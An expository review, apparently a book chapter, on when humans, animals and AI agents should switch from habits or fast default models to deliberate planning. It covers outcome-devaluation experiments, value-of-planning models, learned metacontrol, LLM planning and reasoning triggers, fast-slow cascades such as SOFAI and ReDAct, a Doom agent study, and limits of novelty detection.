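When a system has the wrong goal, evidence of the mistake has to come from a source that doesn't share that goal. Anderson and Perlis describe a system that controls simulated trains in response to typed commands. A user asks it to send "the Boston train" to New York, and it sends one of several trains in Boston. The user replies, "No, send the Boston train to New York." This reply is the system's first evidence of a mistake. An earlier program would send the same train again. The improved system treats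 the apparent contradiction as a sign that it chose the wrong train, and picks another.

### Mistakes that cannot be undone

Failure-based triggers also assume that the system can still act after the failure. For the pedestrian in Paris, the first failed expectation may be a car horn from the left. In Tambe and Rosenbloom's simulation, an agent that learned only from outright failure would have to get caught before it could learn.

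Anderson and Perlis describe a satellite that received a command to turn and look at an object away from Earth, but no command to turn back. It turned as instructed, and its controllers could no longer reach it. A check on whether it had turned correctly would have found no problem. Anderson and Perlis suggest that a general expectation of frequent contact with Earth might have saved it. The satellite could have turned back by itself after a long enough silence.

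That would have worked because the satellite could still move. If the manoeuvre had used up its last fuel, the same expectation would have failed too late to help. An irreversible action has to be checked beforehand. PLANEX does this to some extent by confirming that the conditions for the next step hold, and Soar's look-ahead can reveal bad consequences if its model of the world includes them. But Soar looks ahead only after an impasse, and a well-practised action may not produce one. SwiftSage's rule for critical steps avoids this problem by calling the larger model before the agent acts, even if nothing has gone wrong, but someone still has to specify in advance which steps are critical.

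## Estimating when planning is worth its cost

A trigger could apply the cost-benefit rule at every step instead of relying on a list of critical steps. It would estimate the value of planning, which is the extra future reward an agent can expect from planning now rather than carrying on, minus the cost.

Being uncertain about a choice is different from being likely to benefit from more thought. Someone calling a coin toss has no idea how it will land, but thinking won't help. Someone sending the deposit for a house may be 99% sure of the account number and should still check it, because checking takes seconds and a mistake could lose the money. A rule that triggers deliberation only when uncertainty is high would prompt more thought about the coin toss but no check of the account number.

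### Habits that outlast their purpose

Much of the theory grew out of experiments on rats, beginning with work by the psychologist C. D. Adams. Hungry rats learn to press a lever and then poke their noses into a tray to collect a food pellet. The experimenters next make the food unattractive, either by letting the rats eat their fill of it or by pairing it with illness. Finally the rats get the lever back, but no food arrives, so they can't learn anything new about what the lever delivers. Psychologists call this procedure *outcome devaluation*.

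Rats with moderate training press the lever much less once they no longer want the food, but rats with extensive training keep pressing at about the same rate, even though pressing no longer gets them anything they want.

There are two exceptions. Rats that can choose between two actions, each producing a different food, stop working for a food once it is devalued, even after long training. Reaching into the tray, the last action before the food, also stays sensitive to devaluation, though there is less evidence for this.

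### Letting the less uncertain system decide

Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, explained this pattern with two ways of estimating an action's value. The habit system stores a single number for each action, a *cached value* that summarises how much reward has followed it. The number takes almost no work to look up, but it doesn't record what the reward was, so spoiling the food doesn't change it until the rat presses the lever and gets a bad result. The planning system uses *tree search*, which works through the consequences one at a time (the lever releases a pellet, the pellet now causes illness). It can therefore respond to the change at once, but each step of the search can add error.

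In the model, each system also keeps track of how uncertain its estimate is, measured by its variance, the spread of values it still considers possible. The rule is to use the planner's value for an action if

variance(planner) < variance(habit)

and to use the habit's value otherwise.

In an invented example, the planner estimates early in training that pressing the lever has a 70% chance of leading to reward. Its estimate has a variance of 0.02 and the habit system's has a variance of 0.04, so the planner controls the rat's behavior. After long practice, the variances are 0.015 for the planner and 0.01 for the habit system, so the habit system takes control. If the food then becomes worthless, the planner's estimate drops to zero while the habit system's stays high. Neither variance has changed, so the rule still selects the habit system and the rat presses the lever.

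The planner starts with an advantage because it makes better use of limited experience. Practice reduces the uncertainty of both systems, but tree search errors remain. With two actions and two foods, the rat has less experience of each, which hurts the habit system more, so the planner continues to control behavior. An action right next to the reward needs less searching, so the planner makes fewer errors there. In simulations, the model reproduced the main effect of training and both exceptions.

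Daw and colleagues also separate uncertainty from risk. If an animal knows that a lever delivers a reward half the time, it can't predict the next result, but it does know the lever's value. Their rule therefore doesn't call for planning just because an outcome is random. But the rule doesn't account for how much the animal stands to gain, and it can compare the two systems only after both have finished, so relying on a habit saves no time.

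### Comparing information with lost time

Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray (2011), in *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, base their model on the time saved by not planning. They note that rats at a maze junction often pause and turn their heads from one path to the other before choosing. The rats do this less with practice, which is hard to explain if they plan every choice.

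In their model, the animal plans before judging an action when

value of perfect information > average reward per second × planning time

The right-hand side is the reward the animal could have collected while it was thinking. The left-hand side is what it would gain, on average, by learning the action's true value. That knowledge is useful only if it changes the choice, which can happen in two ways. Let q be the true value, and let Q₁ and Q₂ be the habit system's average estimates for the best and second-best actions. The gain is then

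- q − Q₁, if the action is not the current favourite but turns out to be better than it
- Q₂ − q, if the action is the current favourite but turns out to be worse than the runner-up
- zero in all other cases.

Suppose a rat has learned from experience to expect 5 units of reward from the left lever and either 1 or 7 from the right, with equal probability, for an average of 4. Without planning, the rat presses the left lever. If planning would show that the right lever is worth 7, the rat gains 2 by switching, and if it is worth 1, the rat gains nothing. The information is therefore worth 1 on average. If planning takes two seconds and the rat has been getting 0.3 units per second, it gives up 0.6 by planning, so it should plan. If it has been getting 0.6 per second, it gives up 1.2, so it should press the left lever without planning.

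More practice might narrow the right lever's possible values to 3.5 and 4.5. The rat is still uncertain, but neither value exceeds 5, so finding out which is correct is worth nothing and the rat doesn't plan.

Now the food from the left lever becomes poisonous, so pressing that lever is worth −1. The stored numbers have not changed, so the value of information is still zero. The rat presses the left lever and gets 5 less than it would have gotten from the right one.

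The model misses this change because it computes the benefit of planning only from the habit system's memory. This makes the decision to plan fast, since the planner doesn't have to run first, but it also means that information held only in the planner can't trigger planning. Keramati and colleagues accept that the same problem arises when somebody simply tells a person that things have changed.

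They simulated the lever experiment with 40 or 240 training trials before the devaluation. After 40 trials, the value of information was still greater than the reward given up by taking time to plan, so the simulated animal was planning and changed its behaviour immediately. After 240, it kept pressing the lever and began to plan again only after pressing had gone unrewarded for a while. Planning restarted because the test provided no food. This lowered the average reward, so the animal gave up less by taking time to think, and it also brought the stored values of the two actions closer together.

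People also slow down after a change they can observe. In an experiment that Keramati and colleagues modelled, two symbols required different responses, and the correct responses swapped without warning. People reacted more slowly while working out the new rule, then sped up once they had learned it. The simulation showed the same pattern, with the value of information rising several trials after the swap.

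The two theories make different predictions about a choice between two foods when one is clearly better. Daw and colleagues' rule keeps the planner in control, because the rule doesn't depend on the gap between the foods' values. Keramati and colleagues' rule lets a habit take over, because more information about the worse food wouldn't change the choice. As far as Keramati and colleagues knew in 2011, nobody had tested this.

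Their model also assumes that the planner has perfect information. They acknowledge that this is false early in a new task, when neither system has much information and planning wastes time. Daw and colleagues' rule handles this better because it includes the planner's uncertainty.

### Weaker evidence in people

Overtrained habits have been much harder to produce in human volunteers than in animals. de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, reported five failed attempts. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* describes three more experiments, in which people practised pressing a key for rewards over three days. When pressing began to make rewards less likely, they cut back as much as people with less training. *Investigating habits in humans with a symmetrical outcome-revaluation task* also found no effect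 of repetition, and notes that even the animal result does not always replicate.

Some apparent habits may come from poor experiments. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, warn that if a procedure doesn't devalue the outcome enough, people who still want it will seem to be acting out of habit.

The results on time pressure are clearer. *Interaction between habits as action sequences and goal-directed behavior under time pressure* describes an experiment by Hardwick and colleagues in which one group practised matching four symbols to four keys for 4,000 trials, and another for about 40. Both groups then learned a new version with two of the keys swapped. When they had to answer very quickly, the highly practised group pressed the old key more often. With more than 600 milliseconds to respond, the groups did equally well.

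So practice seems to leave the old response ready without preventing people from overriding it. But these volunteers had already learned about the swap. The experiment shows that they could use that knowledge when they had time. It doesn't show whether they would have stopped to think about a change they hadn't noticed.

### Agents that learn when to simulate

AI researchers have trained networks to choose between acting and thinking, rather than writing down a formula for the value of planning. Training rewards the network for doing the task well and penalizes it for each bit of thinking, so it should learn to think only when that improves its performance enough to outweigh the penalty.

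*Metacontrol for Adaptive Imagination-Based Optimization* (Hamrick, Ballard and colleagues, 2017) uses a simulated spaceship that must reach its mothership with a single burst of thrust while the gravity of up to five planets bends its path. One network proposes a burst. A second, the manager, decides whether to fire the thrusters or first simulate what would happen. It bases this decision on the layout of the planets and on the bursts already simulated and their results. Training penalises the ship's distance from the mothership and adds a fixed penalty for each simulation.

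The manager learned to run more simulations for harder layouts. Hamrick and colleagues compared it with agents that always ran the same number of simulations, using the best number for each level of charge. The manager's total cost was typically 11% lower with a learned simulator and 15% lower with a perfect one. This is good evidence that a learned trigger can beat a fixed amount of thinking on the kind of problem it trained on. Choosing between two simulators of different quality was harder. The manager usually picked the more reliable one, but only 9% of the versions trained to make this choice beat the best fixed-number agent.

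Pascanu, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Learning model-based planning from scratch*, extended the idea to several moves in a row. Their Imagination-based Planner can act, imagine a move from its present position, or imagine a further move from a position it has already imagined. Its manager receives the current state and a compressed record of the real and imagined moves so far. Training penalises fuel use, the final distance from the target and each imagined step. As the researchers raised the penalty for imagining, the agent imagined less, eventually stopped imagining altogether, and flew less accurately.

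A separate maze test included a goal location that the agent had never encountered in training. The agent found it when allowed enough imagined steps, but a fixed rule had replaced the learned manager, and the agent had a perfect model of the maze. The test showed that planning can handle a new goal, but it did not show whether a learned trigger would start planning when a new goal appeared.

In another test, Pascanu and colleagues used a learned manager and arranged the mazes so that the wall layout was a clue to the number of possible goals. The manager could use this clue to decide how to search, and the agent got about 25% closer to the best possible reward than agents with simpler search methods. If the layout stopped indicating the number of possible goals, the manager could search in the wrong way with no sign of a problem.

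The network in *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior* (Jensen, Hennequin and Mattar, 2024) has 20 seconds to move around a small maze, collecting a reward each time it returns to a hidden goal. A move takes 400 milliseconds, and simulating a route of up to eight moves takes 120 milliseconds. The only penalty for simulating is that it leaves less time for moving. Whether the network simulates depends on its internal state, which combines its position, the walls, the time and recent events.

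After training, about 30% of the network's choices were simulations. The network earned less reward when it couldn't simulate, and also when it ran the same number of simulations at shuffled times, so their timing mattered. After it first found the goal, forcing it to run more simulations kept shortening its route back, up to at least 15 simulations. But 15 simulations take as long as four and a half moves, so a slightly shorter route may not be worth the time.

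Jensen and colleagues gave the same mazes to 94 people. People tended to think longer where the network was more likely to simulate, though the correlation was weak (0.19). Distance from the goal predicted their thinking time better (0.27), and the network's correlation fell to 0.07 after the researchers accounted for distance. Brain recordings offer some separate support. In *Distinct replay signatures for prospective decision-making and memory preservation*, Wimmer, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that people's brains rapidly replayed possible routes before a choice, and did so more when planning was more useful.

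The network trained on 8 million mazes drawn from 270 million possible ones, so it had seen at most 3% of them and could clearly choose when to plan in mazes that were new to it. These mazes were new only in a limited sense, since they had the same size, rules and time requirements as the training mazes.

### Planning in language-model agents

Language models can plan by writing out what they intend to do. Many agents write some reasoning before every action, which amounts to always planning. Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Plan*, define the benefit of a new plan, the *planning advantage*, as

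A_plan(c) = E[V(c, new plan) − V(c, old plan)]

Here c is the agent's context, which includes its current observation, recent history and existing plan. V is the expected future reward from following a given plan, and E is the average over the new plans the agent might write. An old plan tends to lose value as the situation develops, so the advantage of replanning grows with time and after surprises.

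The cost has three parts:

C_plan = C_tokens + C_latency + C_noise

The first is the computing needed to write the plan, which grows with its length in tokens, the pieces of text that a model produces. The second is the time that passes meanwhile. It was close to zero in these experiments because the games waited for the agent, unlike Bailo's Doom. The third is the harm from constantly changing course, which Paglieri and colleagues model as

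C_noise = k × f × (1 − Q)

where k is a constant, f is how often the agent plans and Q is the average quality of its plans. If Q is 0.6, planning at every step costs 0.4k, while planning at every fourth step costs 0.1k. Good plans make frequent replanning less harmful.

The agent never calculates the planning advantage or the harm from instability. These two quantities explain why a certain frequency of planning should be best, but the agent has to learn that frequency during training from the rewards it receives.

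Paglieri and colleagues first tested how much the frequency of planning matters by having an untrained 70-billion-parameter Llama model plan at fixed intervals. The model played 100 games each of Crafter, a simple game similar to Minecraft, and a task that required finding a path through a partly hidden network. In both, it did better when it planned every few steps than when it planned at every step or never. On the path-finding task, it backtracked most often when it planned at every step, as the theory predicts for an agent that keeps changing its plan.

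The best planning frequency depended on the model and the task. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best on the path-finding task with no plan or a single plan at the start, perhaps because the task was too easy to require more planning. A smaller Llama model got sharply worse in Crafter as it planned more often.

A model asked to plan "only when necessary" usually planned at every step or not at all. Paglieri and colleagues therefore trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in two stages. It first learned to imitate 1,024 Crafter games played by a 70-billion-parameter model, then improved through reinforcement learning in the same game. At each step, the trained agent could write a new plan before acting or continue with the old one.

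In the example games, the larger model had planned at a regular interval, chosen at random for each game from 2 to 12 steps. The examples therefore taught the small model how to mix planning with acting, but not when to plan. The small model had to learn that from the game's rewards.

| Model | Training | When it plans | Average reward | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70B | None | Never | 0.343 | 560 |
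| 70B | None | Every 4 steps | 0.379 | 11,511 |
| 70B | None | Always | 0.349 | 38,836 |
| 8B | Reinforcement learning only | Never | 0.274 | 505 |
| 8B | Reinforcement learning only | When it chooses | 0.210 | 10,819 |
| 8B | Examples only | When it chooses | 0.343 | 1,870 |
| 8B | Examples, then reinforcement learning | Never | 0.298 | 878 |
| 8B | Examples, then reinforcement learning | When it chooses | 0.387 | 1,714 |

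The fully trained small model slightly outscored the large model at its best planning frequency and wrote 85% fewer tokens. Both training stages were necessary, since with reinforcement learning alone, the model that could plan did worse than the one that couldn't.

It is harder to say how much of the improvement came from good timing. The large model had no training in Crafter, so comparing it with the small one doesn't isolate the effect of timing. The small model's results, 0.387 with plans and 0.298 without, show the benefit of having plans at all. Measuring the effect of timing would require a comparison with a small model that has the same training but plans every four steps, and that comparison is missing. The closest evidence is another language model's judgment that 41% of the fully trained agent's plans were replaced for a good reason, up from 35% before reinforcement learning.

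The learned trigger was also sensitive to the details of training. Early attempts to penalise frequent planning, invalid actions and long answers often produced agents that never planned. When the researchers loosened the constraint that kept the model close to its starting point, it tended to plan once at the beginning of a game and never again. In a later test, penalising each token of planning made the agent plan less but hardly affected its score. Paglieri and colleagues think that a well-trained agent absorbs planning into its ordinary responses. If so, its deliberation has become a default, as happens with chunking in Soar, and the default may not suit a game with different rules.

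### When the environment changes

Paglieri and colleagues trained and tested their agent in Crafter, a game that generates a new map each time but keeps the same rules, tools and dangers. Their results therefore don't show whether the agent would plan more if, say, a familiar recipe stopped working.

A related question is how far ahead an agent should plan. *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (2026) found that, on well-defined data tasks, planning the whole task at once and replanning only when necessary was as accurate as planning one step at a time and used fewer tokens. Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability*, tested agents that couldn't see their whole environment. Long and short plans again led to similar accuracy, but agents with short plans made fewer failed attempts and needed more calls to the model. Those extra calls may be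 worthwhile where a failed attempt does real damage.

A plan also has no value if the agent doesn't follow it. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) reports that agents with a generic plan-then-act design followed the structure of their declared plan in only 22% to 45% of runs.

Switching to planning at the right time helps only if the planner still works in the new situation. *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning* (2026) tested a 1.7-billion-parameter language model that planned well in the domains it had trained on. In two new domains, none of its plans for 500 problems was valid. The model mostly followed the rules for individual actions but looped or wandered without getting closer to the goal. Planning more often would only have used more time and computation there. Handing the problems to a different planner or a person would have been more useful.

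## Confidence as a trigger in fast-and-slow AI systems

An agent can learn when planning is worthwhile, but it usually has to practise the task first. Many AI systems instead use a signal they already have, the confidence of a fast default component in its answer. If that confidence is below a threshold, the system passes the case to a slower solver, a longer chain of reasoning or a larger model.

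Engineers call this a *cascade* when it passes a request from a cheap model to a more expensive one. A *router* instead picks a model before any has answered. This avoids running the fast model on hard requests, but the router has to estimate each request's difficulty from the request alone.

The average cost of a cascade is simple to work out:

cost per decision = fast cost + escalation rate × slow cost

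If the fast model costs a fortieth as much as the slow one and the system escalates 15% of decisions, the total is 0.025 + 0.15, or 17.5% of the cost of always using the slow model. Accuracy is harder to predict, because it depends on which 15% the trigger selects and how well the slow model does on them.

### Escalating single steps to a larger model

Most cascades and routers choose one model for a whole request. Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues (2026), in *ReDAct*, applied the idea to agents that take many steps in a row, where one bad step can ruin the task. A small language model reasons about each step and proposes an action. The system then computes an uncertainty score from the probabilities that the model gave to the action's tokens:

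U = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) / n

Here n is the number of tokens and each p is one token's probability. U is about 0.11 if every token has a probability of 0.9, and about 0.69 if every token has a probability of 0.5. When U exceeds the threshold, the system discards the proposed action and a larger model reasons about the step from scratch. The researchers set the threshold so that this would happen about five times per task.

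They tested this score and two similar ones on 2,411 steps that GPT-5.2 had labelled as right or wrong. The AUROC was 0.68 to 0.71 when they computed the scores from the action, and 0.60 to 0.68 when they used the reasoning before it. The scores are moderately informative, though this result relies on an AI judge's labels.

The main tests used ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, and MiniGrid, where the agent has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The table shows the results for an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model backed by GPT-5.2.

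| Who decides | ALFWorld success | ALFWorld cost | MiniGrid success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model only | 68.3% | $9 | 85.5% |
| Small model, with random steps escalated | 77.0% | $14 | 93.0% |
| Small model, with uncertain steps escalated | 80.8% | $16 | 95.0% |
| GPT-5.2 only | 78.3% | about $45 | 99.0% |

On ALFWorld, escalating about 15% of steps to the large model matched the large model's performance at roughly a third of the cost. On MiniGrid, the combination scored four points lower than the large model.

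Random escalation, though, produced 8.7 of the 12.5 points gained on ALFWorld, which leaves 3.8 for the confidence signal. That difference is only slightly larger than its statistical error of about 3 points, but Piatrashyn and colleagues found that escalating by confidence beat random escalation for every pair of models they tried.

The large model's turns on ALFWorld also came mostly late in a task. As an attempt went wrong, the small model became less certain, so the trigger was partly responding to failures already under way. Late steps also take more compute, because the model has to read the whole history of the task each time.

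### SOFAI's two-stage check

SOFAI, short for Slow and Fast AI, also calculates whether escalating to a slow solver is worthwhile. *Fast, slow, and metacognitive thinking in AI* (Bergamaschi Ganapini, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) describes a design with fast solvers that rely on past experience, slow solvers that reason about the case at hand, and a separate metacognitive module that chooses between them. The module uses models of the world, other agents and the system itself. The model of the system records past decisions, which solver made them and how they turned out.

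The researchers tested the design on finding routes through a grid. Some squares and moves carried penalties, and the system didn't know in advance where these were or where the goal was. Each move went through these steps:

1. The fast solver proposes a move and reports its confidence.
2. The module calculates its trust in the fast solver, which is the lower of two numbers: the reported confidence and the share of the solver's past moves that broke no constraint.
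3. If trust is above a risk setting between 0 and 1, and the route so far is going about as well as usual, the module accepts the move.
4. Otherwise, it divides the time the slow solver is likely to need by the time remaining. If the result is more than 1, there isn't enough time, and the fast move stands.
5. If there is enough time, the module compares this cost with the improvement in reward that it expects from the slow solver, and runs the slow solver if the improvement is at least as large. It also occasionally tries the slow solver at random.

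Suppose the fast solver is 90% confident, but only 70% of its past moves broke no constraint. Trust is then 0.7. With a risk setting of 0.5, the move stands if the route is going normally, but with a setting of 0.8, the module continues to the cost calculation. If the slow solver needs 20 of the remaining 200 milliseconds, its cost is 0.1, so an expected improvement of 0.3 on the same scale is enough to run it.

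*Thinking Fast and Slow in Human and Machine Intelligence* explains that the first stage is a quick, rough check, which avoids spending effort on the more careful second stage when the fast answer is good enough. Between tasks, the module also uses only the slow solver to rework some recent routes. If the new routes are better than the originals, it uses the slow solver more readily in future.

The results below are averages over 500 routes on each of 10 grids. Each move subtracted 4 points, each broken constraint subtracted 50 and reaching the goal added 10, so rewards closer to zero are better.

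| System | Reward | Moves | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast solver only | −622 | 21.6 | 26 ms |
| Slow solver only | −208 | 11.5 | 236 ms |
| SOFAI | −156 | 16.3 | 100 ms |
| SOFAI, with a fast solver that makes 25% of its moves at random | −122 | 9.4 | 70 ms |

Some randomness helped because a fast solver that always chose the best move it knew could get stuck in a loop. When the fast solver moved entirely at random, SOFAI mostly used the slow solver, so it did about as well as the slow solver alone. With better fast solvers, SOFAI used them more as it gained experience, much as Soar replaces search with learned rules.

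SOFAI saves time more reliably than it improves reward. In further experiments with four constrained moves, the slow solver alone averaged a reward of −158, while the versions of SOFAI with a 25% random fast solver and the standard tolerance for poor progress averaged about −200. These versions took around 30 milliseconds, compared with 101 for the slow solver.

These results also may not reflect the confidence check. At a risk setting of 1, trust can never exceed the setting, so every move goes on to the cost calculation however confident the fast solver is. When Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues raised the setting from 0 to 1, broken constraints fell from 1.75 to 0.94 per route and the slow solver's share of moves rose from 22% to 34%. The average reward at setting 1 is the same as in the last row of the table, which suggests that the main results used that setting too. If so, SOFAI did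 well because of its cost calculation and its records of past rewards, and its confidence check had no effect.

Some later versions replace confidence with a direct test of the answer. For planning problems, SOFAI used a language model as the fast solver, and a program simulated each plan to check whether it reached the goals. If the plan failed and there was enough time, SOFAI called a conventional planner. *Dual Process Motion Planning* (Yan, Fabiano and Abate, 2026) applied the same approach to robot movement, calling the slow solver only when the fast solver's path hit an obstacle or missed its destination. With such a test, high confidence alone can't get a wrong plan accepted. But the test needs the right goal and an accurate model of the obstacles.

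### Models that choose how much to reason

A single language model can also do both fast and slow processing. A reasoning model normally writes a long chain of working before its answer, even for easy questions. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptThink*, found that skipping the working made little difference on easier competition maths problems. They then trained models to decide at the first token whether to reason.

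Their training favours skipping when

accuracy without reasoning + δ > accuracy with reasoning

and when the left-hand side is also above the original model's accuracy. The bonus δ is the price of deliberation, so with their value of 0.05, reasoning has to add at least five percentage points to be worthwhile. The original model never skipped its reasoning, so it had no examples of skipping to learn from. The researchers therefore forced half of the practice answers to start without reasoning.

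The table shows a 7-billion-parameter model before and after this training. The first three tests cover mathematics, from school problems to olympiad level. The last, MMLU, has multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects.

| Test | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Tokens before | Tokens after | Answers without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 87.9% | 91.0% | 682 | 309 | 99.6% |
| MATH-500 | 90.2% | 92.0% | 3,674 | 1,875 | 76.6% |
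| AIME 2024 | 53.5% | 55.6% | 10,306 | 8,599 | 6.3% |
| MMLU | 63.4% | 63.6% | 1,257 | 856 | 16.4% |

The model reasoned more on harder maths, as intended. Although it had trained only on maths, it also reasoned about most of the MMLU questions, which is encouraging because the original model's accuracy there dropped to 51.2% without reasoning. But the gains in accuracy may come from extra practice at maths rather than better decisions about when to reason. Another model, which trained on the same problems but always reasoned, gained one point on the maths tests. It used only 9% fewer tokens, whereas Zhang and colleagues' model used 40% fewer.

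In *Thinkless*, Fang, Ma and Wang (2025) trained a smaller model to begin each answer with one of two markers, for short or long reasoning. A correct short answer earned a reward of 1, a correct long answer slightly less, and any wrong answer −1. Because the marker was one token among hundreds or thousands, standard training gave it very little weight, and the model could quickly settle on one mode for every question. Weighting the marker separately from the rest of the answer prevented this.

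They compared their model with routers that sent each problem to either a reasoning model or a short-answer model. One router used a 7-billion-parameter model to choose, and another chose at random.

| System | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always reasons | 28.0% (18,063 tokens) | 86.1% (5,675) | 83.5% (1,919) |
| Thinkless | 27.3% (7,099) | 81.8% (2,555) | 84.2% (624) |
| Router | 16.7% (9,296) | 79.5% (2,748) | 85.9% (563) |
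| Random router | 14.7% (8,093) | 76.1% (3,096) | 82.1% (1,086) |

The router did best on the school problems, where it hardly ever chose reasoning. On AIME it sent only 47% of the problems to the reasoning model and did little better than chance. It may have misjudged how hard the problems were for the small models answering them, whereas Thinkless had learned from its own successes and failures. Thinkless reasoned about every AIME problem and still used 61% fewer tokens, so part of its saving came from shorter reasoning rather than from the trigger.

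Commercial models now make similar choices. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Steering thinking*, Claude decides whether and how much to reason for each request. Developers choose one of five effort levels. At the default, "high", Claude almost always reasons, while at "low" it skips reasoning on simple tasks. Developers can also change how readily Claude reasons with an instruction such as "When in doubt, respond directly", but Anthropic warns that the exact wording can matter and advises them to measure the effect on their own tasks.

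According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, the developer sets the reasoning effort and can change it during a conversation. The cheaper GPT-6 Luna can run without reasoning, but GPT-6 Astra can't. Neither company's guide gives figures for how accurately its models predict when reasoning will help, so it is unclear whether the results from small research models apply to them.

Once a model has started to reason, it also needs a way to stop at the right time. *SOMA* (Qian, Shi and colleagues, 2026) points out that fast decision models usually do nothing after they hand over a case. In the paper's system, the fast model monitors the slow model's reasoning about every 256 tokens for problems such as repeated checking of a finished answer. It first inserts a reminder, and ends the reasoning only if the behaviour continues. This cut reasoning by 36% in one model and 16% in another without lowering average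 accuracy. With a version that watched for questions with missing information, one model declined to answer 87.2% of unanswerable questions, up from 70.5%.

### A confidence trigger in Doom

Bailo's October 2026 study of Doom is unusual in testing both how informative confidence is and what happens when an agent relies on it in a running game. The study is small, with one author and 33 live games on a single map.

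The fast models chose among commands such as attacking an enemy, collecting an item, opening a door or going to the exit. For the offline tests, a rule-based expert supplied the correct answers to 600 such questions. One fast model, a version of Laya with 0.4 billion parameters, got 56% right, and the reasoning model got 69%. Passing a random 30% of decisions to the reasoner would give

0.7 × 56% + 0.3 × 69% ≈ 60%

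Passing on the 30% of decisions in which Laya was least confident gave 75%. Passing on only decisions that Laya had got wrong would have given 76%, so confidence was almost as good as a perfect trigger.

Bailo had picked Laya and the 30% rate using the same questions he tested them on, which makes the result look better than it is. When he picked them on half of the games and tested them on the other half, the gain over random escalation was 13 points, or 8 when the options were in random order. The combination did not reliably beat the reasoner alone. Its main benefit was coming close to the reasoner's accuracy with a fraction of the calls.

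Across nine fast models, each tested with the options in two orders, the gain from using confidence rose with the AUROC of that confidence. The rank correlation was 0.87, where 1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly. Accuracy was a poor guide to the gain, since models with similar accuracy differed widely in AUROC.

Laya had the highest AUROC (0.89), but its confidence tracked the kind of situation rather than whether each answer was right. It was right on 98% of the questions where the correct choice was to fight and on none where it was to leave by the exit, and its confidence was high in fights and low at exits. Within each kind of situation, its AUROC was only 0.52, close to chance. Two other models' confidence separated right answers from wrong ones much better within each kind (0.74 and 0.77), but their overall AUROC was about 0.6 and escalating by confidence did not improve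 their results.

A trigger can therefore work well simply by recognising the kinds of situation a model handles badly. A fixed rule to escalate every exit decision might catch many of the same errors, if the agent could recognise those decisions in advance. Confidence like Laya's would not help in an unusual fight where the normal response was wrong.

Escalating 30% of decisions was impossible in live play because the reasoner wrote a median of 1,300 tokens per decision and the game required a new decision every half second. Bailo therefore had the reasoner choose plans that could last up to 45 seconds. He compared a low-confidence trigger with triggers for lack of progress, such as standing still or repeating a command. He also tested a control that used the same triggers but replaced the reasoner with a fixed instruction to explore. The table gives averages over three games for each version.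 These games used a different release of Laya, with an AUROC of 0.77.

| Version | Map squares visited | Doors opened | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast model alone | 77 | 5.3 | 0.7 |
| Reasoner, called on low confidence | 66 | 8.0 | 2.0 |
| Reasoner, called on lack of progress | 83 | 8.7 | 1.7 |
| Reasoner, called on either | 83 | 8.0 | 1.3 |
| Fixed order to explore, on either | 83 | 9.7 | 2.7 |

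No version of the agent reached the exit. With the fixed order, the agent covered as much ground as it did with the reasoner's plans and opened slightly more doors, so most of that progress came from committing to explore. The reasoner may have helped the agent survive, but three games are too few to be sure.

The same happened with the Laya model that had done so well offline. On its own, it stood still for all three games. With the triggers and the reasoner it visited 66 squares, and with the fixed order it visited 81, though it died more often. The offline test could not show the value of exploring because the rule-based expert never counted "explore" as a correct answer.

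Closed doors were the main obstacle to the reasoner's plans. Bailo had told it that some doors in Doom need keys, but the game's description of a door didn't include whether it was locked. In 17 of the 25 cases where a closed door stopped a plan, the reasoner concluded that it needed a key and usually went to look for one. It chose to open the door only once, although the doors on the route to the exit were ordinary.

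## Detecting novelty, and the theoretical limits on it

A default's confidence can stay high in an unfamiliar situation, so a trigger could instead measure novelty directly, as the distance between the present situation and those the system learned from. AI researchers call this task *out-of-distribution detection*. Usually, a program learns only from familiar inputs and must then flag inputs that come from a different distribution.

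### Novelty and low confidence

The default can handle some new situations well. For example, a program that learned to read handwritten digits may read printed ones correctly the first time it meets them, in which case escalating them would be a false alarm. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) distinguish such changes, which don't alter the right answers, from the arrival of an entirely new class. A program that can answer only "cat" or "dog", for instance, cannot correctly label a picture of an aeroplane.

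A learned response can also fail in a situation that looks familiar, as in the medical cases where Chen and colleagues altered only the key evidence. A detector that measured overall resemblance would probably have missed those changes.

### Which differences count

Every situation is new in some respect. No two frames from a car's camera match pixel for pixel, so a detector that counted every difference would flag every frame as new. It has to ignore most differences, and may then ignore one that matters. For example, a kerb in Paris looks much like a kerb in London, but the traffic comes from the opposite direction.

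Yang, Yu and Desell (2025), in *Can We Ignore Labels In Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, prove a version of this for detectors that learn without labels. Such a detector relies on a network trained on a substitute task, such as matching two altered copies of the same photograph. The network compresses each photograph and keeps only the information the task requires. If a person's expression is statistically independent of that information, the compressed version contains no information about expression, and no detector that uses it can detect a new expression. This is true even if the training photographs are selected by expression.

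The proof assumes that the two kinds of information are completely independent and that the network discards all unneeded information. When the two kinds are only nearly independent, detection may be possible but is unreliable.

Standard tests can hide the problem by taking familiar and foreign images from different datasets, because a detector can then use almost any difference between the datasets to identify the foreign images. Yang and colleagues instead randomly divided the labels within one dataset into familiar and foreign. Existing detectors that learn without labels failed under the conditions the theory had identified.

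### Density models

One way to detect novelty is to train a model to estimate how probable each input is, given the familiar data, and flag the improbable ones. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, found that this can fail badly. A model they trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, assigned higher probabilities to photographs of house numbers than to the photographs it had trained on.

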